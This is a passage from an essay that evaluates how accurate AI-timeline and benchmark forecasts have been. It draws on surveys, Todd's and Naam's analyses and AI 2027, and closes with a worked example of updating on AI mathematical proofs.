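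After about 1973, though, few experts thought human-level AI was a realistic prospect for the next few decades. Muehlhauser's collection contains only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992, all based on the growth of computing power. He thinks the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about selling expert systems. The usual argument that experts have wrongly predicted the imminent arrival of human-level AI for seventy years therefore rests largely on forecasts a few people made in the first fifteen or so of those years. Those forecasts justify some caution about enthusiasts, but not a large correction to the results of a survey of thousands of people.

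Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala statistically analysed 95 predictions and, as RAND's review reports, could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts or from earlier forecasts that had failed. Forecasters tended to put AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the prediction. However, Armstrong and Sotala used an earlier version of the collection that Muehlhauser examined, which relied heavily on a few circles. Their result is therefore a fair reason to distrust published predictions, but weaker evidence about researchers in general.

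RAND's review doesn't score any forecasts of AGI, because none can be shown to be right until AGI arrives. It rates how robust six kinds of evidence are:

- High: growth in the computing power used for training, capital investment, and the shift toward shorter timelines.
- Medium: the continued improvement of models as companies use more computing power and data.
- Low: specific arrival dates and forecasts of the economic effects.

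The ratings measure how consistent and independent the evidence is, and explicitly not how well it predicts dates. The review's high rating for the shift therefore reflects confidence that opinion has moved, not an endorsement of the shorter timelines. Opinion may have moved too far or not far enough.

### Scores on recent forecasts

Forecasts of narrower achievements can be checked much sooner. After ChatGPT's release, Asterisk checked the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey and concluded that researchers' forecasts of progress had been "just right". That conclusion is now out of date, and later studies have mostly found forecasts too cautious, at least about test scores.

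An early analysis of this kind, published by Open Philanthropy, examined a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, measures of research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Raising all of these forecasts on the theory that people always underestimate AI would have made most of them worse. The author warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

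In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. He included his own forecasts, most of which he made as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel from August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
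| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task completed 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

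Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and that AI experts had come closer. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that readers would have done well to assume that anything company leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may also turn out too high.

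He gives two reasons for his errors. AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected test scores to keep rising by the same number of points. Benchmark scores tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. He says his forecasts improved once he had corrected both mistakes.

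Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers in a survey with the scores AI systems reached that year. The respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for OSWorld, which tests simple computer use (60% against 72.6%), and for the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench (62% against 82%). Todd's panel expected less progress on FrontierMath over a longer period, so the people who chose to answer this survey may have been following the benchmark more closely.

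The five entries in Todd's table all depend on the same faster improvement in language models, so anyone who failed to predict it would have been too low on every entry, and the errors shouldn't be counted as separate failures. The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters also underestimated progress on its tournament's AI questions, including the Olympiad, so they had now made this mistake in two different periods. It is reasonable to raise their next benchmark forecast slightly, but by less than last time, because people like Todd have already adjusted.

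In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam makes nearly the opposite complaint about forecasts of real work. He compared the task lengths projected in *AI 2027* and in extrapolations of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Real research tasks were messier, and the ones AI could complete were much shorter than the projections implied. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time inside OpenAI also grew far more slowly than projected. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks having to use tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong.

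Todd and Naam can both be right, since forecasters could have underestimated test scores and overestimated what those scores mean for ordinary work. Naam's findings are more relevant to HLMI, which requires AI to do every task, not just those with an answer key. But he had little data on Anthropic, where METR measured the acceleration. The revenue figures also suggest that Todd's results aren't purely academic, because customers pay for usefulness rather than benchmark scores, though the figures don't show how much of the work AI did without help.

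How accurate *AI 2027* looks depends on what is measured. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Lifland and colleagues estimated in August 2026 that events overall were moving 70–90% as fast as it had predicted. But it greatly underestimated the largest AI company's earnings, which it put at $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

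The largest error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, although full validation may take years. In late November Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved another Millennium problem, the Riemann Hypothesis, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

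If these results hold up, researchers were wrong by 28 years about an ability that HLMI includes. They had also expected the mathematics 12 years after HLMI, which is impossible if HLMI means being able to do everything. Their 2042 date for HLMI evidently wasn't based on careful thought about mathematics, so we can't work out the right HLMI date by correcting the mathematics forecast.

A result this surprising can justify either a large or a small update. A forecaster who starts with a 20% chance of short timelines might have given the proof a 20% chance if timelines are short and 4% if they are long. Her overall chance for the proof was then about 7%, the same as Todd's, and its arrival should raise her probability of short timelines to 56%. Another forecaster who also starts at 20% might think mathematics is unusually easy to automate, because a computer can check millions of attempted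 proofs without human help. She might have given the proof an 8% chance if timelines are short and 7% if they are long. Her overall chance is also about 7%, so the proof surprises her just as much, but she should move only to 22%. The two forecasters disagree about whether the same methods will work where no computer can check the answer, and Naam's data from inside OpenAI and Google are more direct evidence about that than another proof would be.
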